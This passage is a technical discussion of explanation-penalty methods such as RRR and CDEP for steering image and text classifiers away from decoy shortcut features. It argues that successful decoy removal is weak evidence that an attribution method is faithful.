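Repainting the square in another digit's shade changes its brightness by at least 25 levels, whereas a gradient measures the effect of a very small change. Suppose a network sorts the shades into ten bins and gives the same scores throughout each bin. The gradient at the square would be zero in every training image, even though a shade from another bin would change the answer. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary (the point where the network's answer changes) and therefore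 capture a feature's importance less well than some other methods. In the linear model, the sum of log-probabilities avoids this problem for confident predictions, but not where the scores themselves are flat. Ghitu and colleagues later proposed a variant of RRR, called R4, that penalizes attributions in a region around each training image as well as at the image itself.

Another limit is that a gradient scores each pixel separately. Single pixels mean little to people, so Ross and colleagues warn that both the scores and the masks can be hard to work with. This is not a problem for a grey square in a known position, but it is for a colour that covers the digit. On coloured digits, *Learning to Look* lists the same 0.1% accuracy for RRR as for the unpenalized network.

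## Penalizing contextual decomposition scores

Contextual decomposition (CD) can give a single score to a group of pixels, such as all sixteen pixels of a decoy square. Rieger and colleagues built their penalty, CDEP, on these scores. CDEP worked about as well as RRR on the usual decoy digits. On digits whose colour reveals the class, CDEP raised test accuracy but RRR did not. CD scores also miss some things because of the rules CD uses to divide up a network's output.

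### How CD splits a network's output

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, devised CD for LSTMs, networks that process text word by word. They wanted to score phrases because scores for single words can mislead. In "used to be my favorite", other attribution methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative, since the phrase as a whole is negative. CD gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, extended the method to other networks, including the convolutional networks used in CDEP's image experiments.

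The user first picks a group of input features. CD then writes each layer's output as the sum of $\beta$, the part that comes from the group, and $\gamma$, everything else. At the input, $\beta$ contains the group's pixel values and $\gamma$ contains the values of the remaining pixels. The group's CD score for a class is the $\beta$ part of the last layer's score for that class, before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

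Each kind of layer has its own rule. A fully connected or convolutional layer multiplies its input by weights $W$ and adds a constant $b$, the bias. The multiplication applies to $\beta$ and $\gamma$ separately, but the bias belongs to neither, so CD shares it out in proportion to the size of the two products. If $u = W\beta_{i-1}$ is the group's product and $v = W\gamma_{i-1}$ is the product for the rest, the new parts are

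$$
\beta_i = u + \frac{|u|}{|u|+|v|}\,b, \qquad
\gamma_i = v + \frac{|v|}{|u|+|v|}\,b .
$$

Most of these networks also contain ReLU layers, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones alone. Here CD applies the ReLU to the group's part on its own and assigns whatever remains of the output to the rest:

$$
\beta_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1}), \qquad
\gamma_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1}+\gamma_{i-1}) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1}).
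$$

A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. CD finds the position of the largest value in the ordinary calculation and keeps the $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from that position.

### One unit worked through

For example, if a single unit computes ReLU(3·decoy + digit − 2) and both inputs equal 1, it outputs 2. To score the decoy, CD first multiplies each input by its weight, which gives 3 for the decoy and 1 for the digit. It then splits the bias of −2 in the same proportion, giving −1.5 to the decoy and −0.5 to the digit. That leaves $\beta = 1.5$ for the decoy and $\gamma = 0.5$ for the digit, and the ReLU changes neither. When both products are positive, as here, the rules divide the output in proportion to them.

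Other ways of measuring the decoy's importance in this unit give other numbers:

| Measure | Value for the decoy |
|---|---|
| CD score | 1.5 |
| Input gradient | 3 |
| Fall in output when the decoy is set to 0 and the digit stays | 2 |
| Output when the decoy stays and the digit is set to 0 | 1 |

Removing the decoy lowers the unit's sum from 2 to −1, but the output can't fall below 0, so the gradient is larger than the effect of removal. The CD score is smaller than that effect because CD credits a quarter of the output to the digit, even though the digit alone would produce no output. If reliance means the change in output when the decoy is removed, neither attribution measures it accurately, although both correctly show that the decoy matters.

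CD can miss a decoy's effect when the decoy suppresses a unit. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(3·digit − 2·decoy). With both inputs again at 1, its output is 1. The ReLU turns the decoy's part, −2, into 0, so the decoy's CD score is 0, but removing the decoy would raise the output from 1 to 3. If a decoy acted only by suppressing hidden units in this way, its CD score would also be zero for every class in the last layer, however much the network's answers depended on it.

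A group's score can differ from the sum of its members' scores because the members can interact. In the same unit, the digit alone scores 3 and the decoy alone scores 0, but the two together score 1.

The original rule for LSTMs, from Murdoch and colleagues, would have shown the suppression. It adds the parts in every possible order and averages the change each part makes. In this unit, the decoy changes nothing if added before the digit and lowers the output by 2 if added after it, so its score would be −1. After an earlier version of CD did poorly on deep image networks, Singh and colleagues dropped this kind of averaging rule for ReLU layers and began to divide the bias between the two parts.

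They judged these changes by how the heat maps looked. Dividing the bias reduced the noise, and the new ReLU rule kept scores from becoming "unrealistically large in areas that should not be influencing the model's decision". This makes the maps more plausible, but a decoy is an area that does influence the decision even though it should not. On their smaller networks for digits and film reviews, the changes made little difference.

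Other evidence that CD scores are accurate was also indirect. Murdoch and colleagues compared the scores of single words with the coefficients of a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, trained on the same film reviews. The correlation was 0.76 for CD, 0.72 for the closest competing method and at most 0.51 for the others. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, it was 0.52 for CD and 0.56 for one competitor. High correlations show that CD assigns sensible sentiments to words, but the LSTM may not use words the way the logistic regression does. In *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, Singh, Ha and Yu (2021) offer the highest-scoring phrases as a check, such as "a pretty amazing accomplishment" for positive reviews. This check has the same weakness, because accurate attributions for a badly trained network would not always look sensible.

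### The CDEP loss

CDEP adds the CD scores to the prediction loss:

$$
L(\theta) = \sum_i\sum_c -y_{ic}\log f_\theta(x_i)_c \;+\; \lambda \sum_i\sum_S \big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - t_{i,S}\big\rVert_1 .
$$

Here $i$ runs over the training examples, $c$ over the classes and $S$ over the groups of features the user wants to control. The target $t_{i,S}$ is the importance the user thinks group $S$ should have. The double bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. For a decoy, the group is the set of pixels under the mask and the target is zero.

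Researchers can also set a target that increases a feature's importance. Rieger and colleagues did this with CDEP on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending by criminal defendants, to make a network place more weight on race and its interactions with other features. They wanted to reduce the share of defendants who did not reoffend but whom the network would have recommended for incarceration. That share fell from 47% to 39% for black defendants and from 22% to 20% for white defendants, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. When they hid race from the network instead, the shares were 44% and 23%. These figures are averages of only five runs, with standard deviations of up to four percentage points.

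Before comparing the scores with the target, Rieger and colleagues pass the CD output, which is the pair $\beta$ and $\gamma$, through a softmax. For class $k$, the term in the penalty becomes

$$
p_k = \frac{e^{\beta_k}}{e^{\beta_k}+e^{\gamma_k}} .
$$

A softmax across the classes would not work with a target of zero. Its values would always add up to 1, so the penalty would be the same for every network and training could not reduce it.

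The softmax changes the meaning of a zero target, because the share $p_k$ can approach zero but never reach it. It also depends on the rest of the image as well as on the decoy:

| Decoy's part $\beta_k$ | Rest of the image $\gamma_k$ | Share $p_k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | −5 | 0.993 |
| −5 | 0 | 0.007 |

A decoy that contributes nothing to a class can thus receive almost no penalty or almost the maximum. The penalty is small when the decoy contributes much less than the rest of the image, and a strongly negative contribution from the decoy lowers it further.

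The network can therefore reduce the penalty while still relying on the decoy. If $\gamma_k$ is 0 for all ten digits and the decoy contributes nothing, the ten shares add up to a penalty of 5. If the decoy instead contributes 0 to one digit and −5 to each of the others, the penalty is only 0.56, although the network's answer depends entirely on the decoy. If it contributed 5 to that one digit and 0 to the others, the probabilities would be the same as in the second case, but the penalty would be 5.49. Training may never reach such a solution, but the example shows that a lower penalty does not necessarily mean less reliance on the decoy.

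### Computing the penalty

RRR has to differentiate twice, because its penalty already contains a derivative. CD scores contain none. The program computes them on the way forward through the network, at roughly the cost of one extra forward pass, and then differentiates the combined loss once. In the first worked unit, replacing the decoy's weight of 3 with a variable $w$ gives

$$
\beta = w - \frac{2w}{w+1}, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dw} = 1 - \frac{2}{(w+1)^2},
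$$

which is 0.875 at $w = 3$. Training can therefore lower the score directly by lowering the weight.

The difference matters most when researchers adapt a large pretrained network to a new task, because they often freeze its early layers and train only the last few. CDEP then needs derivatives only for those last layers, whereas a gradient penalty must still compute derivatives back to the pixels and keep every layer's intermediate values in memory.

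Rieger and colleagues say CDEP is often orders of magnitude faster and more memory-efficient than recent gradient-based methods. But in their measurements on Decoy MNIST, with no frozen layers, CDEP showed no advantage over RRR. They also timed a penalty on expected gradients, an attribution that averages gradients over many reference inputs.

| Method | Seconds per pass through the data | Peak GPU memory (GB) |
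|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | 4.7 | 0.027 |
| RRR | 11.2 | 0.046 |
| Expected gradients | 17.8 | 0.046 |
| CDEP | 17.1 | 0.068 |

CDEP needed about 50% more time and memory than RRR, so its practical advantage depends on the size of the network and on how much of it stays frozen.

### Grey squares and coloured digits

For both digit datasets, Rieger and colleagues trained a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They tried penalty strengths between 0.1 and 10,000 and, on Decoy MNIST, chose the best by its score on validation data. The test accuracies, in per cent, are averages over thirty runs, followed by standard deviations:

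| Dataset | Unpenalized | CDEP | RRR | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 60.1 ± 5.1 | 97.2 ± 0.8 | 99.0 ± 1.0 | 97.8 ± 0.2 |
| ColorMNIST | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 31.0 ± 2.3 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 10.0 ± 0.1 |

On Decoy MNIST, all three penalties nearly eliminated the damage from the decoy. The 1.8-point gap between RRR and CDEP over thirty runs is too large to put down to chance, but it matters little in practice. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* later found the same order, with accuracies of 78.9% for the unpenalized network, 97.1% for CDEP and 98.8% for RRR. CDEP can score the square's pixels as a group, but this brought no visible benefit here.

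On ColorMNIST, where no mask can separate colour from shape, Rieger and colleagues reasoned that a single pixel can show only a colour, while a shape requires several pixels. They therefore penalized the CD scores of single pixels but let groups of pixels keep high scores. For each batch of training images, they drew pixel positions at random, favouring places where the training digits often have strokes, and set their target scores to zero. The penalty thus encodes a general assumption about pixel interactions, whereas a mask marks the location of a cue.

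CD implements this idea only roughly. For example, a unit that computes ReLU($a + b - 1$) gives no output unless both pixels are bright. The penalty should not discourage this unit, because it responds to a combination of pixels. But when both pixels equal 1, CD splits the unit's output of 1 into a score of 0.5 for each pixel, so the penalty also discourages units that detect shapes. A gradient penalty does too, because the input gradient for each pixel is 1.

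One pixel usually contributes little to a class score, so $\beta_k$ is close to zero and its softmax share is close to $1/(1+e^{\gamma_k})$. The penalty then depends mostly on the rest of the image, so training can reduce it by raising the class scores in general. The experiment does not separate this effect from the intended one.

CDEP nevertheless had a large effect. Its 31.0% accuracy is three times what guessing would give. If colour always led to a wrong answer and shape led to the right one 98% of the time, as on plain MNIST, the network would have judged about a third of the test digits by shape. Rieger and colleagues therefore claim only a partial shift from colour to shape. The results in the paper's code repository, *deep explanation penalization*, show a somewhat smaller improvement, from 0.5% to 25.1%.

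The 10.0% accuracy with expected gradients is no better than chance. The network reached it only when the penalty was strong enough to make it give the same answer to every image, which is right for about one digit in ten. Rieger and colleagues also tried a variant recommended by the method's developers, which penalizes differences between the attributions of the red, green and blue channels, but it did no better than chance either. RRR left accuracy at the level of the unpenalized network.

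These results show that a penalty on single-pixel CD scores can have an effect that the two gradient penalties did not have in the same experiment. Rieger and colleagues inferred that CD also measured the network's use of colour correctly, but that is a separate question.

### Skin lesions

For the skin-cancer images with coloured patches, Rieger and colleagues used VGG16, a convolutional network pretrained on everyday photographs, and trained only its fully connected layers. They gave the two diagnoses equal weight in the loss because benign images greatly outnumber cancerous ones. CDEP penalized the score of each patch, treating its pixels as a group.

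They report two measures. F1 combines the share of cancers that the network finds with the share of its cancer diagnoses that are correct, and it is high only if both are. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen cancerous image gets a higher cancer score than a randomly chosen benign one. The results are averages over three runs:

| Training | F1, images without patches | F1, all images | AUC, images without patches | AUC, all images |
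|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Unpenalized, patch images left out of training | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| CDEP | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| RRR | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

CDEP improved F1 on images without patches by 0.05. Leaving the images with patches out of training, which requires no attribution, improved it by 0.03. The remaining 0.02 is uncertain because it is based on three runs with standard deviations of up to 0.012. It may also be due to the larger training set, since the CDEP network trained on the images with patches as well and so had many more images.

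Rieger and colleagues conclude from RRR's low score that penalizing gradients impeded the learning of relevant features, but they did not train RRR under the same conditions. Memory limits restricted it to batches of 16 images, and higher learning rates made the calculation break down, so they used a rate of 0.00001, a thousandth of the 0.01 they list for the skin-cancer task in general. They acknowledge that these constraints ruled out a wider search for good settings. The low score could therefore come from the settings, the gradient penalty or both. Training an unpenalized network with the RRR settings would help to tell which.

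The later comparison in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* gives some reason to suspect the settings. On ISIC19, a related collection of skin images, the unpenalized network reached 88.4% accuracy, RRR 88.1% and CDEP 87.9%. No method improved accuracy. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but RRR did not do the kind of damage that Rieger and colleagues observed. Rieger and colleagues could not test expected gradients on the skin images because training was too slow and needed too much memory.

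Rieger and colleagues also examined their networks with GradCAM, an attribution method that produces coarse heat maps from a convolutional layer. After training with CDEP, the maps showed less importance on the patches. This is better evidence than a fall in the CD scores would be, because the penalty did not act on GradCAM directly. However, it still compares attributions and does not measure how much the networks rely on the patches.

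### Planted words

In the text experiments, Rieger and colleagues used an LSTM, and each group consisted of planted words. An LSTM repeatedly multiplies information from the current word by information from earlier words. CD expands these products, assigning terms that come only from the chosen words to $\beta$ and terms that involve any other word to $\gamma$. A planted word's score therefore excludes its interactions with the rest of the sentence.

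CDEP raised test accuracy with all three kinds of planted cue:

| Cue in training | Unpenalized (%) | CDEP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "text" or "video" inserted in every sentence | 56.6 ± 5.8 | 75.4 ± 0.9 |
| "a" in positive sentences, "the" in negative ones | 57.8 ± 0.8 | 68.2 ± 0.8 |
| "she" in positive sentences, "he" in negative ones | 64.2 ± 3.1 | 78.0 ± 3.0 |

CDEP recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost to the inserted words and just over a third of the loss from the articles. The baseline is the 86.2% accuracy that Singh and colleagues reported in their 2018 paper for an LSTM trained with the same public code on the unaltered sentences. The pronoun scores cover only test sentences with "he" or "she", so they can't be compared with this baseline.

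These accuracies alone don't show whether the networks still followed the cues or had learned less about sentiment than a network trained on clean sentences. Rieger and colleagues list no gradient penalty for the text experiments, so the results show that CDEP helped, but not that the improvements required CD scores.

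## What the removal of a decoy says about the attribution method

Ross and colleagues justify their penalty by arguing that if explanations are faithful, making them agree with expert knowledge should make the model's behaviour agree with it too. Treating a successful run as validation assumes the converse, that if the behaviour improved, the explanations must have been faithful. This doesn't follow, because penalizing an unfaithful attribution might also remove the decoy, even if penalizing a faithful one always does.

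In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) hold that researchers can validate a method by testing whether it helps to steer a model away from known misleading cues. They limit the claim to a stated training objective and add that such experiments do not replace other tests of faithfulness.

Rieger and colleagues judged the attribution scores in the penalty by the outcome of training, both when it succeeded and when it failed. They took the rising accuracy on the coloured digits as a sign that CDEP had "meaningfully captured" the colour bias. From RRR's poor results on the skin images, they inferred that "penalizing gradients is not helpful in penalizing higher-order features".

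### Different maps, the same trained network

The RRR penalty depends on the attribution only through the sum of its squared scores inside the mask. Let $a_d$ be the correct score of pixel $d$, and let $m_d$ be 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere. Now suppose that a faulty method reverses the sign of every score in the square, multiplies it by a constant $c$, and puts arbitrary numbers $r_d$ everywhere else:

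$$
a'_d = \begin{cases} -c\,a_d & \text{if } m_d = 1,\\ r_d & \text{if } m_d = 0.\end{cases}
$$

If the experimenter also divides the penalty's coefficient by $c^2$, the penalty is the same as before:

$$
\frac{\lambda}{c^2}\sum_d \big(m_d\,a'_d\big)^2 \;=\; \frac{\lambda}{c^2}\sum_d m_d\,c^2a_d^2 \;=\; \lambda\sum_d \big(m_d\,a_d\big)^2 .
$$

This equation holds for every possible setting of the network's parameters, so the derivatives that drive training are equal too. Two runs that start from the same parameters and process the images in the same order will produce the same network, apart from rounding errors. Here is an invented example with five pixels and $c = 10$:

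| Pixel | Correct score | Faulty score |
|---|---|---|
| In the square | 0.6 | −6 |
| In the square | −0.8 | 8 |
| On a stroke | 2.0 | 0 |
| On a stroke | −0.5 | 0 |
| Empty background | 0 | 300 |
| **Penalty** | 1.00 (with λ = 1) | 1.00 (with λ = 0.01) |

The correct map scores a stroke highest. The faulty one scores an empty pixel highest, leaves out the strokes, and shows each pixel of the square affecting the output in the wrong direction. Ross and colleagues would have recovered the same 96% accuracy on Decoy MNIST with either kind of map.

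Other distortions would also leave the penalty unchanged. The penalty sums the squared scores, so a method could shuffle the sixteen scores within the decoy square. It could even swap the scores of two images in the same training batch, so that the map for a 7 showed how the network had used the square on a 3.

On Decoy MNIST, the mask covers 16 of an image's 784 pixels, so the other 98% of the attribution map never enters the loss. Test accuracy therefore can't confirm that the map is right about the digit's strokes, or about whether the decoy square mattered more than the strokes, which is the comparison people usually use a heat map to make.

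Such a contrived method may not be used in practice, and input gradients come from the same formula at every pixel, so if the formula works in the corners, it is reasonable to expect it to work on the strokes. But that expectation rests on knowledge of the formula, not on the test accuracy. The same formula can also be accurate in one place and inaccurate in another. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Raising $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the gradient is 5 at $x = 0$ and only 0.034 at $x = 1$, so it greatly overstates the effect at the first input and greatly understates it at the second.

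Ross and colleagues also tested a version without human masks, in which the first network's largest gradients determined the masks for the second. The result of this version does depend on scores outside the square. On Decoy MNIST, the second network recovered the baseline accuracy, although nobody had specified where the squares were. If the gradients had been much larger on the strokes than on the square, the masks would have missed the square. The result is therefore some evidence that the gradients ranked the square highly, which a run with an experimenter's mask cannot provide. It doesn't test the gradients' signs or overall scale.

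### The same argument for CDEP

CDEP passes the CD scores through a softmax, so its penalty depends on their sign as well as their size. If the rest of the image contributes 0 to a class, a contribution of 5 from the decoy gives a penalty of 0.993 and a contribution of −5 gives 0.007. Reversing the signs would therefore change training. Multiplying the scores by a constant would also change it, because the softmax isn't proportional to its inputs and no change in $\lambda$ can compensate.

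A successful run doesn't confirm the signs and the scale of the attributions. A network trained with the wrong signs would be a different network, but it might also ignore the decoy.

The argument about the rest of the map applies to CDEP with little change. The loss contains only the scores of the feature groups that the experimenter chose to penalize. A method that returned the correct CD score for the square and a random number for any other group would produce the same trained network. The rest of the image enters the calculation through the remainder $\gamma$, but $\gamma$ is not the score that the strokes would receive if they were chosen as the group. In the earlier example of a unit that computes ReLU(3·digit − 2·decoy), the remainder is 1 when the decoy is the chosen group, but the digit receives a score of 3 when it is the chosen group.

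On the coloured digits, where CDEP had its clearest advantage over the gradient penalties, Rieger and colleagues penalized only the scores of single pixels. CD's main attraction is that it can score groups of features, but the loss included no group scores. The rise in accuracy therefore can't show that CD scores shapes correctly, even if it shows something about how CD scores single pixels.

### What a working penalty requires

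A penalty can remove a decoy only if the decoy's attribution score is nonzero on enough of the training images while the network relies on it. On images where the score is zero, the penalty is also zero and has no effect on training.

Lowering the penalty must also lower the reliance. Let $R(\theta)$ be the network's reliance on the decoy, averaged over many images and measured in a way that varies smoothly with the parameters $\theta$. Let $P(\theta)$ be the penalty before multiplication by $\lambda$. In a small training step of size $\eta$, the penalty changes the reliance by about

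$$
\Delta R \;\approx\; -\,\eta\,\lambda\;\nabla P(\theta)\cdot\nabla R(\theta).
$$

The change is a reduction if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. This reduction must also outweigh the effect of the prediction loss, which often increases reliance on the decoy because the decoy helps predict the training labels.

Finally, the network needs another rule to learn. On Toy Color, Ross and colleagues repeatedly masked whatever the previous network had relied on. The first two networks learned the dataset's two rules, and a third, trained with both rules masked, did no better than guessing. They had to raise the penalty's coefficient from 1,000 to 1,000,000 for this, and they caution that such a strong penalty may make the accuracy misleading.

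A score can meet all of these requirements without equaling the network's reliance, or even being roughly proportional to it. Two invented scores show how much a useful penalty can differ from a faithful attribution.

The first is a crude score for each corner pixel in Decoy MNIST, calculated by summing the squared weights that connect the pixel to the first hidden layer. If the network uses the grey squares, some of these weights are nonzero. A strong enough penalty on the score would drive them towards zero and cut the corners off from the rest of the network, which would then have to rely on the strokes. But the score is useless as an attribution because it is the same for every image, so it can't show whether the network recognized a particular 7 by its strokes or by its grey square.

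The second score is 1 if repainting the square changes the network's answer and 0 if it doesn't. For an individual image, this matches the network's reliance on the square almost by definition. But a tiny change in the weights rarely changes the answer, so the derivative of the score is zero almost everywhere. Adding the score to the loss would not change ordinary gradient training, and the network would keep using the decoy.

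### When success is informative

Removing a decoy is weak evidence for the attribution method if almost any penalty can do it. The evidence is much stronger when only one penalty succeeds and its rivals fail, because it is then more plausible that its attribution scores captured something the others missed.

Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes. Let $F$ mean that the attribution is faithful and $S$ that the penalty succeeds. Then

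$$
P(F\mid S) = \frac{P(S\mid F)\,P(F)}{P(S\mid F)\,P(F) + P(S\mid \text{not }F)\,P(\text{not }F)} .
$$

The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and both rows start from a probability of 0.50 that the attribution is faithful:

| Task | Chance of success if faithful | Chance of success if not | Probability of faithfulness after success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
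| Hard | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.30 |

A faithful attribution would almost certainly succeed on the easy task, but it is only 1.2 times as likely to succeed as an unfaithful one, so success there barely changes the estimate. On the hard task, it is 12 times as likely to succeed. Matching a single success on the hard task would take about fifteen independent successes on easy tasks. Repeated runs with new random starting weights don't count as independent, because they all test the same attribution on the same task.

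Decoy MNIST looks like an easy task. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023) compared penalties built on four kinds of explanation: input gradients, CD, GradCAM and influence functions, which estimate how individual training examples affect a prediction. All four brought test accuracy to between 97% and 99%, close to the 98.8% the network reached when trained without decoys.

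Different attribution methods still gave conflicting maps for these networks. Friedrich and colleagues measured the share of the square's pixels that each map marked as important. For the network trained with RRR, the share was 0% with input gradients, 13% with GradCAM and 32% with LIME. For the network trained with the GradCAM penalty, it was 12% with input gradients and 1.5% with GradCAM. They took this as a sign that the networks still relied on wrong reasons. But a network that does as well on randomly shaded squares as one trained without decoys can't depend much on the shade, so the maps may be inaccurate. The shares are rough because they depend on a threshold, but it is hard to see how all these maps could be accurate. If some are inaccurate, an attribution doesn't have to be very faithful for its penalty to succeed on Decoy MNIST.

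The coloured digits are a better candidate for the hard task, since neither gradient penalty got above chance. The inference by Rieger and colleagues is strongest here. Its weak point is the 0.05 in the table. The failure of two rival methods doesn't establish how often an unfaithful attribution would succeed, because those methods also used different penalty formulas. CDEP's single-pixel penalty rewards a network for raising its class scores in general, and if that helped, inaccurate pixel scores might have worked too.

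A more direct way to estimate this probability is to deliberately break part of the penalty and see whether the penalty still works. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, did this for visual question answering, in which a network answers questions about images. In their main dataset, the wording of a question often predicts the answer in training, but the relationship between wording and answer changes at test time. They studied two methods, HINT and SCR, that use gradient-based scores to push the network towards image regions that people consider relevant.

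With the human annotations, test accuracy rose from 40.1% to 48.2% for HINT and 49.1% for SCR. Accuracy was similar when Shrestha and colleagues inverted the annotations to favour the irrelevant regions (48.0% and 49.2%), and when they used random annotations that changed on every pass through the data (48.1% and 49.2%). The human annotations produced somewhat better maps, with the highest scores more often on relevant regions, but this brought no extra accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues explain the improvement as a general weakening of what the networks had learned from the training questions, and a penalty that used no attribution worked about as well.

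This experiment corrupted the annotations but didn't change the attribution method. It still undermines the view that the gain validates the method on this task, because if annotating the wrong regions works equally well, the gain can't show that the scores identified the right ones. The result may not carry over to Decoy MNIST, where the misleading cue is a square in the image itself and a misplaced mask could leave the network free to use it.

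*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) partially defends these methods. It argues that many training and test questions lack the visual information needed to answer them from the right region. It also finds that, in the GQA dataset, a common way of matching annotations to objects marks an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, compared with 2.6 when the matching uses the objects' meaning. Such noise would shrink the difference between right and wrong annotations, but it would not explain why random annotations raised accuracy by eight points.

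### When a penalty fails

Failure to remove a decoy doesn't prove the attribution unfaithful. Ross and colleagues write only that behaviour "should" improve, and whether it does also depends on the mask being right, the penalty having a suitable strength, and the optimizer finding a good solution. You can't tell from a failed run alone which of these went wrong. RRR's low scores on the skin images, for instance, could come from its unusual training settings and not from any fault in the gradients.

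Rieger and colleagues' explanation, that gradients can't deal with higher-order features, also fits poorly with their experiment on coloured digits. They reason that a single pixel is enough to show a colour, and input gradients score single pixels, yet RRR still failed. This may be because a network that recognizes shapes also has nonzero gradients at the digit's pixels, so penalizing them discourages the network from using shape as well as colour. If so, perfectly accurate scores would have the same problem.

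Two of the methods tested in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* use GradCAM. One penalizes GradCAM scores in the decoy square, and the other, a version of HINT, rewards them on the object. On a decoy dataset made from pictures of clothing, the network scored 58.3% with neither method, 78.6% with the penalty and 58.2% with the reward. Judging GradCAM by only one of these methods would make it look faithful if that method were the penalty and unfaithful if it were the reward. But GradCAM can hardly be to blame for the reward's failure, since the penalty used it too. The difference lies in how the methods used the scores, because rewarding high scores on the object doesn't require the network to stop using the square.

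### The attribution after training

Successfully removing the decoy also doesn't settle whether the attribution should describe the network during training or the finished network. The penalty uses the attribution scores during training, while the network still relies on the decoy. Users may want an attribution map of the finished network, whose scores the penalty has altered.

Dembinsky and colleagues found that attribution maps can become less faithful even when a network learns to rely less on a decoy. They trained networks on pictures of clothing with a coloured patch that matched the class in 95% of the training images. One training objective improved accuracy on images with randomly coloured patches, shifted the network's reliance from the patch to the object, and moved the attribution maps towards the object. They then tested faithfulness by altering pixels in the order of their attribution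 scores and checking whether the highest-ranked pixels had the earliest and largest effects on the output. By this measure, the maps became less faithful with every attribution method they tried.

Their explanation is that training shifted the maps towards the object more than it shifted the network's behaviour. The unpenalized network's maps could score well because they highlighted the patch that the network was using. The objective combined attribution penalties with training on altered images, so the better accuracy may not have come from the penalties. Dembinsky and colleagues also tested attribution penalties alone, which raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

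Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, report a similar gap without using a decoy. They trained a brain tumour classifier with a penalty that makes its heat maps change consistently when the scan is flipped or cropped. The share of the heat map inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%. Of three faithfulness measures based on altering the image, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same.

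## Comparing penalties with each other and with training that uses no attribution

Researchers can test how much the attribution contributes to an explanation penalty by replacing the attribution method with another, or by using only the mask. On the usual decoy digits, neither change makes much difference. On harder datasets the penalties differ widely, but a penalty that does well on one dataset may do badly on another. Training that uses the mask without any attribution often does about as well as the penalties.

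### Expected gradients, GradCAM and influence functions

Expected gradients are a modified version of an older method called integrated gradients, as Bekkemoen and Langseth note, and Erion and colleagues built a penalty on them in 2020. The method averages gradients along the straight line from a reference image $x'$ to the image $x$, then multiplies by the difference between the two pixel values:

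$$
a_d(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,t}\left[(x_d - x'_d)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)\right]
$$

The average is over many reference images from the training data and random values of $t$ between 0 and 1. A single gradient describes the function only near one input, and averaging corrects for this. For Sarpong and Commey's function $1 - e^{-5x}$, the plain gradient at $x = 1$ greatly understates the change in output from $x = 0$, but the score with a single reference of 0 equals that change exactly.

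GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids, one for each filter. It weights each grid by the average gradient of a class score over that grid, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. In 2020, Schramowski and colleagues replaced the input gradient in the RRR penalty with this map. The map is coarse. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* uses a small network with two convolutional layers for Decoy MNIST. If its pooling windows are the usual two by two, each cell of the last grid responds to a block of 14 by 14 pixels, a quarter of the image. A cell over the decoy square then also responds to part of the digit, so the penalty can't separate the two cleanly.

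Shao and colleagues used influence functions in 2021. In their simplified version, they score a pixel by differentiating the loss once with respect to the pixel and once with respect to the network's parameters. The score estimates how much changing the pixel in a training image would alter what the network learns from that image. The penalty multiplies this score by the input gradient and squares the product, so a successful run doesn't test influence functions on their own.

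### The same decoys with and without an attribution

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* compares these penalties with counterexamples, a method introduced by Teso and Kersting in 2019 that needs no attribution in the loss. The method adds a copy of each annotated image to the training set, with the same label but random values in the pixels under the mask. The network then trains on many digits whose squares give no information about the label.

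The table lists test accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs. Decoy FashionMNIST consists of pictures of clothing with the same grey squares.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy FashionMNIST | Seconds per run on Decoy MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | 78.9 | 58.3 | 96 |
| RRR | 98.8 | 89.4 | 492 |
| GradCAM penalty | 97.4 | 78.6 | 291 |
| Influence-function penalty | 99.1 | 87.6 | 1,009 |
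| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | 451 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 178 |
| Unpenalized, no decoys in the data | 98.8 | 89.1 | not listed |

On Decoy MNIST, training with counterexamples recovered all the accuracy lost to the decoy. On the clothing images, it recovered about 95% of the lost accuracy, two points less than RRR but nine to eleven points more than the GradCAM penalty and CDEP. Counterexamples require only the mask and random numbers, so recovered accuracy alone is not evidence that an attribution method is valid.

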